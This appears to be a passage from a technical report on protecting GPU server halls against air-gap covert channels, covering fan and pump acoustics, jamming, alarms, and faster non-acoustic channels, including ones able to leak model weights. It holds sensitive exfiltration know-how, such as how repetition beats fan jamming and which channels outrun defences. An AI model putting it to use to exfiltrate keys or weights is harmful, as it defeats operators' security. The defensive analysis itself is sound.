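A fixed speed increases power use by a much smaller percentage in a GB300 rack than in an air-cooled server. If the fans use as much power per kilowatt of heat removed as those assumed for the DGX B300, raising them from 70% to 83% speed adds about 1 kilowatt per rack, less than 1% of the rack's power. Running them at full speed adds 2 to 2.5%. The true figures may be higher, because small fans are usually less efficient than large ones. Even so, an operator of GB300 racks has little reason to choose a locked fan curve over a fixed speed to save energy.

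### Coolant pumps

A coolant pump also has a rotor, and the pitch of its sound depends on the rotor's speed, so it could in principle transmit data as a fan does. Neither Guri's 2020 list of air-gap channels nor the comparison of 15 earlier channels in *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a coolant pump.

Lenovo states that the flow of liquid in a GB300 tray does not change with the temperature of the chips. The flow a rack needs depends on the temperature of the supplied coolant, rising from 59 litres per minute at 25 °C to 177 at 45 °C. If the pumps follow only the supply temperature, the workload does not directly affect them.

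However, the pumps sit in a coolant distribution unit whose controller may have other modes. At 177 litres per minute, a fully loaded rack warms the coolant by about 10 °C, so the returning liquid gets several degrees cooler when the GPUs go idle. If the controller set the pump speed from the return temperature, the pump's pitch would follow the workload. The operator can avoid this by choosing a constant flow and keeping the unit's controls off any network the servers can reach. ServeTheHome notes that units serving a whole row need fewer pumps than units inside each rack, so there are fewer to check.

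### The alternatives side by side

| Defence | What it stops | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed speed | Fan signals to any receiver | 7 to 10% more power for a busy air-cooled server | Malware takes over the BMC or triggers the emergency override |
| Phone bans and searches | Receivers carried or hidden in the hall | Staff time | One missed device, or a radar outside |
| Distance and sound insulation | Weak or distant reception | Space and extra ducting | A more sensitive receiver |
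| Masking noise | Fast acoustic signals | Upkeep and a louder hall | The receiver listens for longer |
| Random fan speeds | Fast fan signals | Fan power and wear | The sender repeats itself, or malware disables the program |
| Tachometer alarms | Long transmissions | Monitoring and false alarms | The key leaks before staff respond |

### Keeping receivers away

A phone ban is the cheapest of these measures and also protects against other channels that a phone can receive. But it depends on every visitor always obeying it. The ban should also cover headphones, because in earlier research that Guri cites, malware turned a PC's plugged-in headphones into microphones.

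An attacker can also hide a microphone in equipment. Islam and colleagues warn that staff may miss very small microphones on servers or racks, and suggest that data-centre operators use electronic detectors as well as visual inspection. This risk is lower for a company that owns every rack than for a shared data centre, though somebody could still tamper with a delivery.

Keeping phones away from computers is easier in a machine hall, where technicians can leave their phones outside, than in an office. Guri detected vibration at several points across two adjacent tables and concedes that a minimum distance is not always practical. People in rooms next to a hall may still be close enough to use radar.

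Islam and colleagues point out that soundproof racks are designed for sites with one or two racks in or near an office. Their foam-sealed doors require special cooling arrangements. A rack with four DGX B300 servers needs about 2.8 cubic metres of air per second at a 70% fan duty cycle, and sound escapes through the openings this airflow requires. A GB300 rack is easier to enclose because it needs only about a quarter of that airflow.

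A thick wall protects less than its sound-insulation rating suggests. It weakens the fan's tone, but it also weakens the hall's background noise, so a microphone on the far side may receive both in roughly the same proportion. The wall helps only once it makes the tone quieter than the noise in the next room, so it gives better protection when that room is a busy corridor than when it is a silent storeroom.

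### Masking noise

Islam and colleagues suggest loudspeakers that imitate server noise, but expect some of the signal to survive because the operator does not know where the attacker's microphone is. Loudspeakers also create a new risk in an isolated hall, because malware that reaches the computer controlling them has a much better transmitter than a fan.

The added noise has to be loud to be useful, because a sender can offset it by sending more slowly. Slowing the sender tenfold takes an extra 10 dB of noise, which would raise an 80 dBA hall to 90 dBA, the US limit for an eight-hour shift.

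Guri proposes countering accelerometers with a separate device on each computer that produces random vibrations. Malware cannot reach the device, so it is more trustworthy than software, but Guri considers it impractical for every computer because each device needs power and maintenance.

### Why random fan speeds only slow the sender

Guri also tested a program that uses the fan to jam the channel. It reads the current fan speed, adds or subtracts a random amount, holds the new speed briefly, returns to the old one and waits before repeating. The phone received more than 30% of the bits incorrectly with the jammer running, while most of the tests without it had no errors.

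An error rate of 30% does not stop a sender who has time. If a fraction *p* of the bits arrive wrong at random, the most information that each transmitted bit can carry is:

capacity = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

At the AiR-ViBeR rate of half a bit per second, this sets a minimum time for a 256-bit key:

| Bits received wrongly | Information per transmitted bit | Minimum time for a 256-bit key |
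|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 8.5 minutes |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 1.2 hours |
| 40% | 0.029 bits | 4.9 hours |
| 45% | 0.0072 bits | 20 hours |
| 49% | 0.00029 bits | 3 weeks |
| 50% | 0 | Never |

Reaching these times would require ideal error-correcting codes, but crude repetition would also work. At a 30% error rate, malware could send every bit 51 times and the receiver could take the majority value. The key would arrive in a little over seven hours, with less than one wrong bit on average.

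Repeating the signal works against jamming because the jammer adds random changes to the speed the malware chose, and these average out. Changes of up to 500 rpm in either direction have a standard deviation of about 290 rpm. The average of 100 independent changes has a standard deviation of 29 rpm, so a deliberate shift of 100 rpm would stand out. If the fan speed is constant, the receiver can only guess, so its error rate is 50% however long it listens.

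Random speeds would also carry no information if the fan controller did not respond to the malware's commands or the chips' temperature. But this requires the same lock as a fixed speed and uses more power, because the random speed can never drop below the safe minimum. If that minimum is 83% and the speed varies evenly between 83% and 100%, the fans use on average 35% more power than at a constant 83%, by the cube rule.

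The jammer is also easy to attack. Guri notes that ordinary malware can evade it unless the jammer runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and that a rootkit (malware hidden at that level) can disable it even there. On a server, the jammer could run on the BMC instead, but a BMC secure enough to run a jammer is also secure enough to hold the fans at a constant speed.

### Alarms on fan speed

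Guri suggests watching for programs that use the fan controls, since normally none should, but rootkits can evade such a monitor. On a server, defenders can also look for a covert signal in the BMC's records. The BMC in a GB300 tray, for example, reports each fan's duty cycle and tachometer signal.

Under automatic control, an alarm can compare the actual fan speed with the speed the fan curve gives for the measured temperatures. A mismatch suggests that somebody has commanded the fans directly. This check misses malware that changes the fan speed by heating the chips, because the fans still follow the curve. The operator would have to look for odd patterns in the workload to detect that.

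The records also need to be detailed. SpiralSpy's three fans can send a key in about a minute, so a log with one reading a minute would show almost nothing. The monitoring software would have to read the fan speeds several times a second and detect changes of 1%. Even then, the alarm might sound only after the key had leaked, and the main benefit would be that the operator would know to replace the key.

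Alarms work best with a fixed fan speed, because any change larger than the fan's normal variation is then suspicious. But malware on the BMC can report false readings. Guri suggests attaching an accelerometer to sensitive computers, which gives an independent check if somebody looks at its records. The accelerometer must have its own isolated connection, because an attacker who took it over would have a receiver in an ideal position.

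### Other sounds

Malware can send data as sound by moving a hard disk's arm back and forth. Zhang and colleagues' comparison lists this channel at 3 bits per second, fast enough to send a 256-bit key in about 85 seconds. Lenovo's GB300 trays use only solid-state drives, so the risk comes mainly from nearby storage servers and ordinary PCs.

Power supplies and other electrical parts also make sound. Coils and capacitors vibrate slightly as the current through them changes, and malware can change the current by starting and stopping calculations. This sound could in principle carry data much faster than fan noise, because no rotor has to change speed and no heat sink has to warm up. Fixed fans do not prevent it, and removing the fans could make it easier to hear. However, halls with Vera Rubin racks may still be loud. A reporter for Tom's Hardware guessed that the noise in NVIDIA's laboratory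 was 80 to 90 dB.

*PIXHELL Attack* (Guri, 2024) describes malware that sends data through the noise a screen makes as it displays certain pixels. An operator can remove this channel by keeping screens out of the hall.

### Faster channels without sound

The largest gap that fixed fans leave is covert channels that don't use sound. The table lists the rates from Zhang and colleagues' comparison and adds the fastest fan channel in the first row. These rates come from different equipment, so they are only a rough guide for an accelerator server.

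| Channel | Reported rate | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fans, read by radar | 6 bits per second | 43 seconds | 42,000 years |
| Magnetic field of a processor | 40 bits per second | 6 seconds | 6,300 years |
| Power line | 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |
| Keyboard lights | 3,330 bits per second | 0.08 seconds | 76 years |
| Radio from memory chips | 300,000 bits per second | Under 0.001 seconds | 10 months |

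Some of these channels are easy to remove. A server in a rack needs no keyboard, and tape can cover its indicator lights. Radio from memory is harder to deal with because every server has memory, and the signal can pass through walls, although the reported range is only 3 metres. It is also the only channel in the table that could leak the weights of a large model within a year.

Vera Rubin racks may weaken the power-line channel. Their capacitors store 400 joules per GPU, enough to cover a 400-watt change for one second, to smooth sudden changes in the power drawn from the grid. That should hide some rapid signals from a receiver outside the rack, but NVIDIA designed the feature to protect the electricity supply and gives no figures for its effect on security.

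TrojPix, the video-cable channel that peaked at 8.1 million bits per second, changes pixels too slightly for people to notice. In a separate test, it delivered a complete data packet over 208 metres. Zhang and colleagues also used it to send a 10-megabyte file over 10 metres without errors in 41.6 seconds. They recommend fibre-optic video connections because over 91% of the bits were still readable after extra shielding was added around the cable.

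### Official standards

Official standards for this kind of leak, known as TEMPEST, concentrate on radio. As Guri summarises them, they limit the strength of an information-bearing radio signal at a given distance and sort certified equipment into zones by the size of the area the operator must control. Limits on radio do not require fixed fan speeds. Guri proposes extending the zones to vibration, with set distances between computers and any device that could sense their vibration. For a machine hall, such zones would have to cover the rooms on the other side of each wall, where a radar could be.
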